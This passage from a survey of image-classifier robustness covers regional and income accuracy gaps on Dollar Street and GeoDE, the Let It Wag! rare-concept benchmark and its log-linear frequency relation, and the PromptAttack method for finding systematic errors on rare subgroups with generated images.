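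ResNets had an average regional gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had larger gaps, of 17.0 and 6.5 points. The researchers reported regional differences of 7 to 20 points, even for CLIP models, although some gaps on GeoDE were smaller. On Dollar Street, the gap grew with ImageNet accuracy, from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the best.

Average accuracy on Dollar Street also improved slowly. For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 on three test sets of sketches, artistic renditions, and objects in unusual poses and settings.

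Neither larger models nor larger training sets reduced the gap, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a trend. The researchers also tried five training methods meant to make ResNet-50 more robust. Only AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, reduced the gap on both datasets, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE.

### Why average progress can widen a gap

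As models' ImageNet accuracy rose, their accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. Suppose each point gained on ImageNet adds 0.7 points in Europe and 0.35 in Africa. A model that is 40 points better on ImageNet would then be 28 points better in Europe and 14 points better in Africa, so the gap between the regions would grow by 14 points.

Part of the widening may come from the weakest models' low accuracy. A classifier that fails almost everywhere cannot have a large gap between regions. Even a pretrained ViT in this study recognised only 23.5% of Dollar Street test images. The gap also tripled only on Dollar Street. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its gap.

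The researchers suspect that the training data favours Western homes. They estimated that almost 60% of a filtered part of LAION, the web dataset used for many CLIP models, resembled Dollar Street's images from Europe and the Americas. An object's overall frequency seems to matter less. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) found only weak correlations, below 0.25, between the number of training images in a class and accuracy on it. But even a common class can have a regional form that is rare in web data.

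### Retraining only the last layer

Richards and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ViT on Dollar Street's training images for five passes. They tested the model on other Dollar Street images and on the GeoDE objects that also occur in Dollar Street.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, average accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
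| Dollar Street, regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE, average accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE, regional gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The gap shrank by 68% on Dollar Street and 66% on GeoDE. Since the features did not change, they must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise objects from African homes, and the old last layer was not using it well. Yang and colleagues' results on spurious correlations were consistent with this.

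However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original ViT could only predict ImageNet classes, which often fit Dollar Street's objects badly. The new layer learned Dollar Street's own labels, which probably explains much of the 53-point gain in accuracy and may explain some of the narrower gap.

The improvement on GeoDE is also uncertain. In the conference version of the study, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the retraining with different amounts of data. When they used all the training images, average accuracy on both datasets was almost the same as in the table above. But the gap was 1.8 points on Dollar Street and 4.3 on GeoDE, the latter barely down from the original 4.9. They do not explain the difference between the two experiments.

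There is better evidence that the regional mix of the training data matters. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a ViT on a fixed number of Dollar Street images. When they raised the share from Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100%, the gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had also retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, which had learned its features from unlabelled images. They replaced about three quarters of that layer's 38,353 ImageNet training images with GeoDE images. Accuracy on new GeoDE images rose from 62.7% to 86.7% in Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% in Europe, and the largest gap between regions fell from 7.2 to 3.6 points. Average accuracy on 13 kinds of Dollar Street object rose from 60% to 69%.

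The last layer therefore seems to cause much of the gap, at least on photographs like those used for retraining. The features are probably flawed too, since the retrained ViT still misclassified 23% of Dollar Street images. Retraining also changes the decisions for every class at once, unlike model editing, which targets single errors.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some Dollar Street classes are matched imperfectly. "Ceiling" becomes "tile roof", "toys" becomes "toyshop", and "medication" becomes "medicine cabinet". These matches lower accuracy everywhere, but they probably lower it more in poorer homes, where a family may own medicine but no cabinet. But they can't explain the whole gap, because CLIP models have large gaps even without using these matches.

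Objects that serve the same purpose can differ in form. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because somebody sleeps on it. A classifier that answers "mat" is arguably right. The paper adds each object's usual name and a description of its function, so that a test can distinguish the two.

In a study by Gustafson and colleagues, annotators disagreed with 18.1% of the labels they checked. When the researchers showed the disputed images to people from several countries, 49% of answers from people in the photo's own region rejected the label, compared with 47% from people elsewhere. Many of these labels are therefore doubtful, but the doubts don't come mainly from outsiders misunderstanding local objects.

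In other cases the label is clearly right but the object looks different from those in the training data, which is the kind of failure the benchmarks are meant to detect. On GeoDE, CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. On Dollar Street, accuracy dropped three times as much for the quarter of classes whose appearance varied most with income as for the quarter whose appearance varied least.

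Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and classifier accuracy. But resolution is only one aspect of image quality, and dark lighting was among the factors most associated with errors on images from low-income homes, along with unusual texture and partly hidden objects. Annotators marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of low-income images and 2.0% of high-income ones. A ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture did 4.1 points better on the low-income images marked this way. In Richards and colleagues' tests, though, training models to rely less on texture slightly widened the regional gap on Dollar Street, from 15.2 to 16.2 points.

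Photos that show several objects may contribute to the accuracy gaps. A picture labelled "spices" may also show a stove and a cooking pot, and a classifier that names the pot is marked wrong. Gustafson and colleagues reduced this problem by counting an answer as correct if the label was among the model's top five guesses, but CLIP's accuracy still fell by 25.7 points from high to low incomes. GeoDE asked for one object per photo and has smaller gaps than Dollar Street, which is consistent with clutter contributing. But GeoDE also has broader classes, and its photographers were internet users from a smaller range of countries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clutter.

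Income and region are also hard to separate. In Gustafson and colleagues' count, 55% of the Dollar Street images from Africa came from low-income homes, compared with none of those from Europe. The conference version of Richards and colleagues' study compared the two continents within the same income quartile. In the two quartiles reported, CLIP was 6.6 and 8.7 points less accurate on images from Africa, so income does not explain all of the regional difference.

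### Results from 2025

The gap on Dollar Street had not closed by 2025. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models, which resemble CLIP, on up to 100 billion different image-text pairs. Every model in the table saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smaller dataset saw each pair about 100 times. The gaps are in percentage points.

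| Model size | Dollar Street, income gap: 1 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs | GeoDE, regional gap: 1 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.5 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Large | 29.7 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Huge | 32.2 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

On Dollar Street, the larger dataset reduced disparity only for the base model, though the researchers conclude more broadly that it reduces disparity. The income gap remains about 30 points. The largest model still misclassified 47% of Dollar Street images, compared with 5% of GeoDE images.

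Google's next version of SigLIP used multilingual data to improve cultural diversity. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2% for one model size, but the gaps in accuracy between income groups and between regions shrank very little or not at all.

Meta's DINOv3 learns from images without captions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% drop in performance from the highest-income homes to the lowest, using an established Dollar Street protocol. Europe's relative advantage over Africa was just over 14%, down from more than 17% for DINOv2.

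On GeoDE, the largest SigLIP models have a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst regions, less than half of what Ramaswamy and colleagues measured for CLIP. But a gap of 2.7 points is large relative to an average error of 4.8%. If the best and worst regions are equally far from that average, the model's error rate is about 1.8 times as high in the worst region as in the best.

These results are for image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors. Many multimodal chat models use an encoder such as SigLIP to process images, so they may inherit its weaknesses. But they might do better by using the rest of the room to infer what an object is for, which a test of the encoder alone cannot measure.

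## Concepts that are rare on the web: Let It Wag!

Let It Wag! is a test set of 290 concepts that rarely appear in CLIP's training data, such as eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. On Dollar Street, the number of training images of an object was only weakly related to accuracy, but most household objects are common. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) studied a much wider range of concepts and found a clearer relation.

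CLIP is usually called "zero-shot" when it classifies images without being trained specifically on a test's classes. The term originally meant recognising things a model had never seen, but the researchers argue that CLIP's success depends largely on how often it has seen the things it recognises.

### Counting a concept

They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, using class names where available and otherwise the nouns in captions and prompts. They then used three steps to count how often each concept appeared in training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

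1. A program picked out the nouns in every caption, reduced them to their dictionary form and listed the captions that contained each one. For a name of several words, it kept the captions that contained all of them. A caption about a sparrow on the roof of a house would therefore count for "house sparrow".
2. RAM++, a model that tags images with concepts from a list, estimated the probability that each concept was in each image. It also received a short description of every concept, written by GPT-4. The researchers accepted a tag only above a threshold of 0.7, because they preferred missing some images to counting wrong ones.
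3. The final count was the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image matched the concept.

The third step matters because captions often fail to describe their images. In YFCC-15M, a dataset from the photo site Flickr, the caption and image had no concept in common in 36% of image-caption pairs. In LAION-400M, the figure was 5%. A manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar figures, 40.5% and 7%.

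More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the counts in different datasets, so collecting another dataset from the web is unlikely to add many examples of them.

### The log-linear relation

The researchers grouped the concepts by frequency and calculated the average accuracy of CLIP models on each group. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

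A(f) ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

Here f is the number of matching training pairs, and b is the gain in accuracy when f increases tenfold. The table shows the accuracy of three ViT-B/16 CLIP models by the number of pairs.

| Training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
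| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

For the LAION-400M model, accuracy rises by an average of 6.2 points from one non-zero column to the next. If that rate held throughout, a concept with 100 examples would be 18.6 points behind one with 100,000. Adding 900 examples would close 6.2 points of that gap, the next 9,000 would close another 6.2, and the last 90,000 would close the rest. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this pattern, in which each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples again.

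Collecting more of the web would be a very inefficient way to get those examples. If the concept's share of the data stayed the same, the dataset would have to grow a thousandfold, from 400 million pairs to 400 billion. Even the experimental dataset of 100 billion pairs that Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used in 2025 is a quarter of that size.

The straight line is only an approximation. Accuracy dipped at the highest concept frequencies for the models trained on CC-12M and the smaller CC-3M. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the dip comes from ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear", and from broad words such as "dog", which cover very varied images.

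### Controls

Common concepts are more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which might explain the trend. One check used a CLIP model trained on a set of 200 million pairs minus the 50 million most similar to test images. Its accuracy was much lower, but the log-linear relation remained, so near-copies are an unlikely explanation, at least for ImageNet. According to an appendix, similarity was measured against ImageNet's validation images, so near-copies of test images from the other 16 classification datasets may still have been in the training set.

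They also tested a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts. The relation held there too, so it isn't limited to web data. It also didn't depend on the wording of CLIP's prompts, or on whether the counts came from captions, images or both.

None of these controls varied a concept's frequency while leaving the concept itself unchanged. Common concepts may be easier for other reasons, such as how the analysis pools 17 classification datasets. A random guess is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 0.5% of the time on CUB, which has 200 bird species. If common concepts come more often from datasets with few classes, some of the slope reflects the datasets rather than concept frequency. This objection is weaker for image retrieval, where the task is to match images with captions and the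 researchers found the same trend.

### How Let It Wag! was made

Udandarao and colleagues chose 290 of the concepts with the lowest counts in LAION-400M. Many are bird species, dog breeds, snakes, flowers or aircraft models, and a few are objects such as letter openers and ladles. Half have fewer than 98 matching pairs, but the most frequent have 9,489. The researchers say they removed concepts with a count of zero, but their list still includes three of these, including the red-necked grebe.

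To build Let It Wag!, researchers searched Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo for photographs dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data. They used an older image network to compare the photographs and discarded the 5% least similar to the rest, along with near-duplicates. They then checked the labels by hand, removed remaining duplicates and gave every class the same number of images, leaving about 130,000 photographs, or 448 per class. Discarding unusual pictures should make the test easier, so odd photographs are unlikely to explain low scores.

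The selection also avoids the main problem with CounterAnimal, since nobody chose these classes by looking at CLIP's errors. But RAM++ is an image recognition model, and if it fails to recognise a species, that species gets a low count and is more likely to enter the test set. Some of the 290 concepts may therefore be hard to recognise rather than rare, and CLIP may also do poorly on them for that reason.

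### Results on Let It Wag!

All 40 CLIP models in the study did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The text reports drops of up to 20 points, but the full results show drops of 11.5 to 36.8 points, and 26 of the models lost more than 20. The table gives some examples.

| Training data | Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | ViT-B/16 | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
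| OpenAI's own | ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 37.9% | 30.5 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 56.6% | 19.6 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag!, which suggests that they are catching up on rare concepts. A ceiling effect on ImageNet may explain part of that slope. Some ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly impossible to tell apart, so the best models have little left to gain on that benchmark.

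Better training data raised scores on Let It Wag! about as much as a larger model did. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-DFN, a filtered web dataset, scored 18.7 points higher than OpenAI's ViT-B/16. When both models were trained on LAION-2B, one with 17 times as many weights scored 19.3 points higher than the ViT-B/16.

### Is rarity really the cause?

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared 41 CLIP models on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that a class's frequency correlated only weakly with its accuracy, and less than for ordinary classifiers. In YFCC-15M, 29 ImageNet classes had fewer than ten matching captions, yet a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them, including 100% on a class with three captions.

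They attribute much of this robustness to how CLIP is trained. An ordinary classifier compares each image with every class at every step, so it can reduce its errors by favouring common classes. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch, where many classes are absent. When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions became much less biased towards common ones.

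The two studies can be reconciled because Udandarao and colleagues plotted averages over many concepts, while Wen and colleagues correlated individual classes. Suppose that accuracy rises by 6 points with each tenfold increase in frequency, but that individual classes scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is only about 0.23 across individual classes but about 0.92 across averages of 100 classes each. Frequency can therefore predict the average accuracy for a large group of concepts well, even if it is a weak predictor for any one of them. Wen and colleagues also found that rare classes did worse on average, with a wide spread.

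A more serious objection is that many Let It Wag! classes, such as small brown birds, are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples, so the accuracy gap with ImageNet reflects both rarity and difficulty. Wen and colleagues found that in datasets of birds, flowers and satellite images, accuracy tended to depend more on frequency than it did in most other datasets. Rarity may therefore reduce accuracy more when classes look alike.

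Counting errors are the other main concern. In the table of accuracy by frequency, the LAION-400M model scored about the same on concepts with no matching pairs as on those with one to ten. CLIP may have learned about the unmatched concepts from related ones, but the count also probably missed many examples. Random errors would usually make the trend look weaker than it is, but errors that mainly affect hard concepts could create a false trend, since RAM++ and CLIP may struggle with the same images. The best evidence against a false trend is that counts from captions alone, which don't involve RAM++, gave similar results.

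In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, a later paper from the same group, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the counts. They report that RAM++ can be over- or underconfident and does not show where in the image a concept is, so they added a second model that has to locate each object.

### Showing rare concepts more often

The most direct way to separate rarity from difficulty is to change how often a model sees the same concepts. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted training images into 50,000 clusters by appearance. In each pass through the data, they drew this many images from cluster i:

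Sᵢ = T × cᵢ^α / (c₁^α + c₂^α + … + c_N^α)

where cᵢ is the size of the cluster, N is the number of clusters and T is the total number of images to draw. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and α = 0 takes equally many images from every cluster. They used α = 0.2, so a cluster 1,000 times as large as another supplies only four times as many images. The smallest clusters have to repeat their images to fill their share.

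With data from DataComp-DFN and the same amount of training, this raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2% with random sampling to 46.5%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both models were tested on the same classes, so the difficulty of those classes can't explain the 10-point improvement on Let It Wag!. The gap between ImageNet and Let It Wag! accuracy shrank from 30.0 to 22.7 points, and class difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap.

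The result also suggests an easier remedy than a thousandfold increase in data, because the method repeats existing images instead of finding new ones. But in a smaller experiment, making the clusters completely equal gave slightly worse results than α = 0.2 on both test sets.

Ghosh and colleagues rebalanced the data by named concept. At each training step they drew 20,480 pairs and kept 4,096, favouring concepts that the batch still lacked. Accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by 1.0 to 2.4 points in their main experiments. The models had little training and scored below 8% on the test, so these gains are substantial in relative terms. However, accuracy on ImageNet rose by more points, so this is weaker evidence that rebalancing helps rare concepts in particular.

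Another option is to deliberately search for the missing images. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes EntityNet, a collection of 32.7 million images, and reports that a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on it reached 38.3% on a test of 1,010 iNaturalist classes, compared with 16.7% for one trained on 1.4 billion general web images. On ImageNet it scored lower, at 61.5% against 69.2%. Targeted collection can evidently make up for a much smaller dataset, but only for the subjects it targets.

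Other studies from 2025 tested the relation on new tasks, mostly with older models. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used photographs of objects that had never occurred together in training. The geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies, which is 10,000 for two objects with 100 and 1,000,000 examples, predicted how well CLIP matched the photographs with captions. One rare object can therefore lower accuracy even when the others in the scene are common. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that unusual pairings of common objects lower accuracy too. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) extends the pattern to properties such as colour, texture and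 camera angle, showing that CLIP was better, with some exceptions, at the kinds of property that captions mention more often.

### Text-to-image models and rare concepts

Text-to-image models learn from similar web data and have similar gaps. Udandarao and colleagues prompted three of them, including Stable Diffusion XL, to draw Let It Wag! concepts. The models often drew the wrong species of bird or type of aircraft, and when prompted for an ocarina, a small wind instrument, they sometimes drew something else.

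To measure this, the researchers compared generated images of the 25 rarest concepts with those of 25 more frequent ones. They matched each generated image to the most similar real photograph and checked whether both showed the same concept. The success rate was 13 points lower for the rarest concepts with Stable Diffusion XL, 11 points lower with Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 points lower with Dreamlike Photoreal. The image encoder used to measure similarity may also be worse at recognising rare concepts, so drawing errors may not account for the whole gap.

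In a separate experiment, six volunteers compared portraits of 360 public figures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with real photographs. The more often a person's name occurred in the training captions, the more accurate the volunteers judged the portraits to be, again in a roughly log-linear way.

Generated test images are therefore least reliable for the rarest classes, where real photographs are also hardest to find. Suppose a generator draws a common class correctly 95% of the time and a rare one 70% of the time, and a classifier recognises 90% of the correctly drawn objects in both. If every wrongly drawn image counts as an error, the classifier would score 85.5% on the common class and 63% on the rare one, a 22.5-point gap caused entirely by the generator.

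Filtering the images with CLIP may not solve the problem. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating views of rare objects, reports that CLIP gives nearly the same similarity score to a rare object's full name as to its general category. A filter based on those scores could reject a picture of a cat labelled as a rare breed of dog, but it would probably accept a picture of a dog of the wrong breed.

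## Searching for rare combinations with generated images: PromptAttack

Let It Wag! tests rare objects, but a common object can also appear in a rare combination of circumstances. The web has many photographs of minivans but hardly any of a small orange one seen from behind in a snowy forest. A test set of ordinary size will probably contain none, so it can't show whether a classifier fails on such images.

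*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) generates the missing images instead. Its method, PromptAttack, combines attributes into prompts, uses Stable Diffusion to generate a few images for each, and ranks the prompts by how poorly a classifier performs on those images.

### A formal definition of systematic error

The user first lists the conditions in which the classifier has to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. Here that means a list of attributes, such as colour and weather, and the possible values of each. Choosing one value for every attribute gives a subgroup z. The classifier's risk on that subgroup is its average loss:

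R_f(z) = average of L(f(x), y) over the images x in subgroup z and their correct labels y

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and L is the loss on a single image.

Some loss is unavoidable. If fog hides so much of a vehicle that it is equally likely to be a minivan or a police van, no classifier can be right more than half the time. The baseline risk R_B(z) is the average loss of an ideal classifier that gives each class its true probability for the image. Metzen and colleagues rank subgroups by the difference:

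R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

A systematic error is a subgroup where this difference is high and whose images a person would recognise as one kind of thing. There is no fixed threshold for "high". A second version of the formula covers the probability that a classifier gives to a particular wrong answer, such as "snowplow" when the vehicle is something else.

### Covering 18,720 combinations with 1,230 prompts

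The main experiment looked for errors on minivans, using five attributes.

| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 4 | front, rear |
| Size | 4 | small, huge |
| Colour | 13 | orange, purple |
| Weather | 6 | snowy, foggy |
| Background | 15 | forest, street |

Each attribute also has a neutral value, which leaves that attribute more or less unspecified. Multiplying the numbers of values for all the attributes gives 18,720 subgroups. With 16 images per subgroup, a full search would need about 300,000 images for this one class.

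Metzen and colleagues reduced the number of prompts with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. The tester chooses a small number t and builds a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t attributes occurs at least once. With t = 3, some prompt must include "orange", "snowy" and "forest", and some prompt must include "rear", "small" and "orange", but no prompt has to include all five. The list must have at least 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 prompts, because each combination of colour, weather and background needs its own prompt. Their list had 1,230, or 6.6% of all subgroups.

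The case for combinatorial testing comes from experience with ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and six or fewer caused nearly all. Nobody has shown that image classifiers follow the same pattern. If an error occurred only when all five attributes had particular values, the search would have about a 6.6% chance of finding it. The search does better if a classifier's loss rises when only three or four of those values are present, because a similar prompt on the list would then reveal the problem.

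*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two ways other researchers have applied the technique, one covering combinations of neurons inside a network and the other covering combinations of objects in the same picture.

### From the definition to 16 images

Calculating R(z) exactly would require every possible image of a subgroup and the true class probabilities for each. Metzen and colleagues use four approximations instead.

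1. They use a sample of 16 images per subgroup instead of all possible images.
2. The images come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, because real ones are too rare to collect.
3. They name the class in the prompt and use it as the label. Each search therefore covers the errors on one class only.
4. They treat the baseline risk as zero. This is reasonable only if the classes don't overlap, so they ignored confusions between minivans and the most closely related vehicle classes in WordNet.

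The second and third approximations fail whenever the generator draws something other than what the prompt describes. The image may be out-of-class, it may show a minivan in the wrong setting, or it may not look like a photograph at all. To make such images rarer, the researchers gave the class word 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt. To limit the damage from the rest, they used the median loss instead of the average:

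R(z) ≈ median of 1 − f(minivan | xᵢ) over the 16 images xᵢ

Up to seven of the 16 images can be out-of-class without pushing the median loss outside the range of the correctly drawn ones. However, the median also hides errors that affect a minority of images. If a classifier misclassified 40% of a subgroup and correctly classified the rest, all with very high confidence, its median loss would be close to zero.

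### Two checks of the method

Metzen and colleagues first checked whether naming attributes in the prompt produces images of the rare subgroups. They defined 100 subgroups of cars by combining five colours, five backgrounds and four body types. They generated 40,000 images with prompts that named the attributes and another 40,000 with the prompt "An image of a car.", then used CLIP to estimate which subgroup each image belonged to. If the images were spread evenly, each subgroup would make up 1% of them. Every subgroup made up at least 0.5% of the images when the prompts named the attributes, while the rarest made up less than 0.01% with the plain prompt.

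CLIP's subgroup label matched the prompt for 89% of the images overall, and for at least 85% in every subgroup. The mismatches include mistakes by both the generator and CLIP.

For the second check, the researchers planted errors in a CLIP classifier that chose between "car" and "truck". They added descriptions that together defined one subgroup, such as a red car, a car with a forest background and a van. The more closely an image matched all these descriptions, the more likely the classifier was to answer "truck". They did this for 20 subgroups and recorded where PromptAttack ranked the planted error among the 100. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the ranking was close to perfect.

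The choice of generator mattered more than image quality. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 2 did much worse than version 1.5, apparently because they often applied the car's colour to the background too. Five denoising steps were enough, even though the pictures looked noticeably worse.

This test is easy in some ways. The researchers described the planted errors in almost the same words as the prompts. They also ranked all 100 subgroups, so the result gives no information about errors in combinations that combinatorial testing leaves out.

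### Minivans classified as snowplows

Metzen and colleagues then tested five ImageNet classifiers, including VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ConvNeXt-B, a newer one. All five assigned very high confidence to the correct class for minivan images generated from a neutral prompt. The table shows, for each classifier, the subgroup with the highest median probability for "snowplow".

| Classifier | Highest-ranked subgroup | Median probability of "snowplow" |
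|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | small, orange, from behind, snowy forest | 31.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | small, orange, from behind, snowy forest | 28.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | small, orange, from behind, snowy forest | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50 | large, black, centre view, snowy street | 18.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | huge, purple, from the front, snowy field | 12.9% |

The highest of 1,230 scores, each based on 16 images, could be high partly by chance. But when the researchers tested the ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images of small orange minivans from behind in a snowy forest, it classified 300 of them as snowplows. When they changed the size, colour, weather and background one at a time, always keeping the view from behind, the ViT still recognised the minivans consistently, so a test that varied one attribute at a time would have missed this error.

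A statistical analysis supports this. The researchers divided the variation in the classifiers' "snowplow" scores into parts due to single attributes and parts due to combinations, and needed at least three attributes to explain most of it. They suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a view from behind hides the plow. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against the training images.

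### Why generated images give poor error rates

Of the images generated from the same prompt, VGG16 classified 25% as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. Metzen and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the images do show minivans, since a better classifier recognises them.

They also searched LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, for real photographs. They used CLIP to find the closest matches to the prompt and filtered the results by hand until they had 16. VGG16 classified eight of these as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B six. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for six out of 16 (about 15% to 65%) is far above the 1% on generated images.

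Tests on the generated images alone would have suggested that ConvNeXt-B had almost no problem with this subgroup. The comparison between classifiers also changed. VGG16 made 25 times as many errors as ConvNeXt-B on the generated images, but the difference on the photographs, eight errors against six, is too small to distinguish them.

The photographs don't give a reliable error rate either. CLIP selected them for their resemblance to a description, so they may look more like snowplows than typical photographs of such minivans would. Other differences, such as more clutter, may also confound the result. Without a matching set of ordinary minivan photographs, we can't tell how many of the six errors are due to this combination.

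Other work suggests that generated images are often too easy for classifiers. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 on images generated from simple prompts and on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Class | Errors on generated images | Errors on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
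| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

The error rate was 17 to 145 times as high on the photographs. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator produces typical, conservative pictures of each class.

Generated images can still be the better choice when there are very few real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) estimated how well COVID classifiers work on different groups of patients, using either a large set of synthetic images or a small set of real ones. Estimates from the synthetic set ranked the groups in the correct order. For female patients under 20, who were scarce in the real set, the synthetic estimate of the F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found) was off by 0.002, compared with 0.114 for the real images. For better-represented groups, the small real set could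 be more accurate. This suggests using synthetic images to decide which groups to examine, and real images to measure the error rate where there are enough of them.

### Demographic subgroups

Metzen and colleagues also searched for errors on images of people. They cite a 2015 incident in which Google Photos labelled two Black people as "gorillas", and wanted to know whether PromptAttack could find such failures before a classifier is in use. They tested two MLP-Mixers, which are neither convolutional networks nor transformers, trained on ImageNet-21k. They defined subgroups by age, gender, geographic region, hair and background, and used combinatorial testing to reduce the number of subgroups from 12,150 to 1,371.

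Both classifiers recognised people in most subgroups. For the smaller classifier, the highest-ranked prompt described an old African man with long hair, and up to 25% of the images in such subgroups scored higher for "ape" than for the human class. Six of its ten highest-ranked prompts described old African men. The larger classifier had lower scores, and eight of its ten highest-ranked prompts described Arab women.

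These percentages don't show how often either classifier would make the error in use. The researchers compared only the scores for "ape" and the human class, and some of the thousands of other classes may have scored higher than both. They also note that the generated images for the top prompt resembled one another and did not represent the group it describes, so the error probably affects a narrower set of images. Measuring how often the error occurs would require varied photographs of real people. The results do show that both classifiers can make a degrading error on some images of people, and that testing one classifier isn't enough to predict which groups another will fail on.

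### What the search can get wrong

If most of a subgroup's images don't show the intended class, even the median is misleading, and PromptAttack will report an error that the classifier didn't make. Metzen and colleagues say only an outside judge, such as a person looking at the images, can reliably rule this out. They believe their prompts were good enough to avoid the problem in these experiments.

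Smaller mismatches between prompts and images were common. Many "rear" views showed the minivan from the side. Stable Diffusion often left out the people when prompted for minivans "in front of sunny people", and it treated "lightning" as good lighting. In such cases, the classifier may really fail on the generated images, but the prompt describes them incorrectly. A developer who responded by photographing minivans in thunderstorms would collect the wrong images.

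Some subgroups are also hard to describe in words, such as those defined by the exact layout of a scene. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), a follow-up study of programs that locate objects in street scenes, gives examples where a small change in an object's pose or size turned an error into a correct answer. A prompt can't control such details precisely, so SCROD builds its scenes from separately controlled parts.

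Finally, PromptAttack can find a classifier's errors only on subpopulations that the text-to-image model can draw, so it will miss errors on any marginalised group of people that the model can't draw.

### Open-ended and human-guided search

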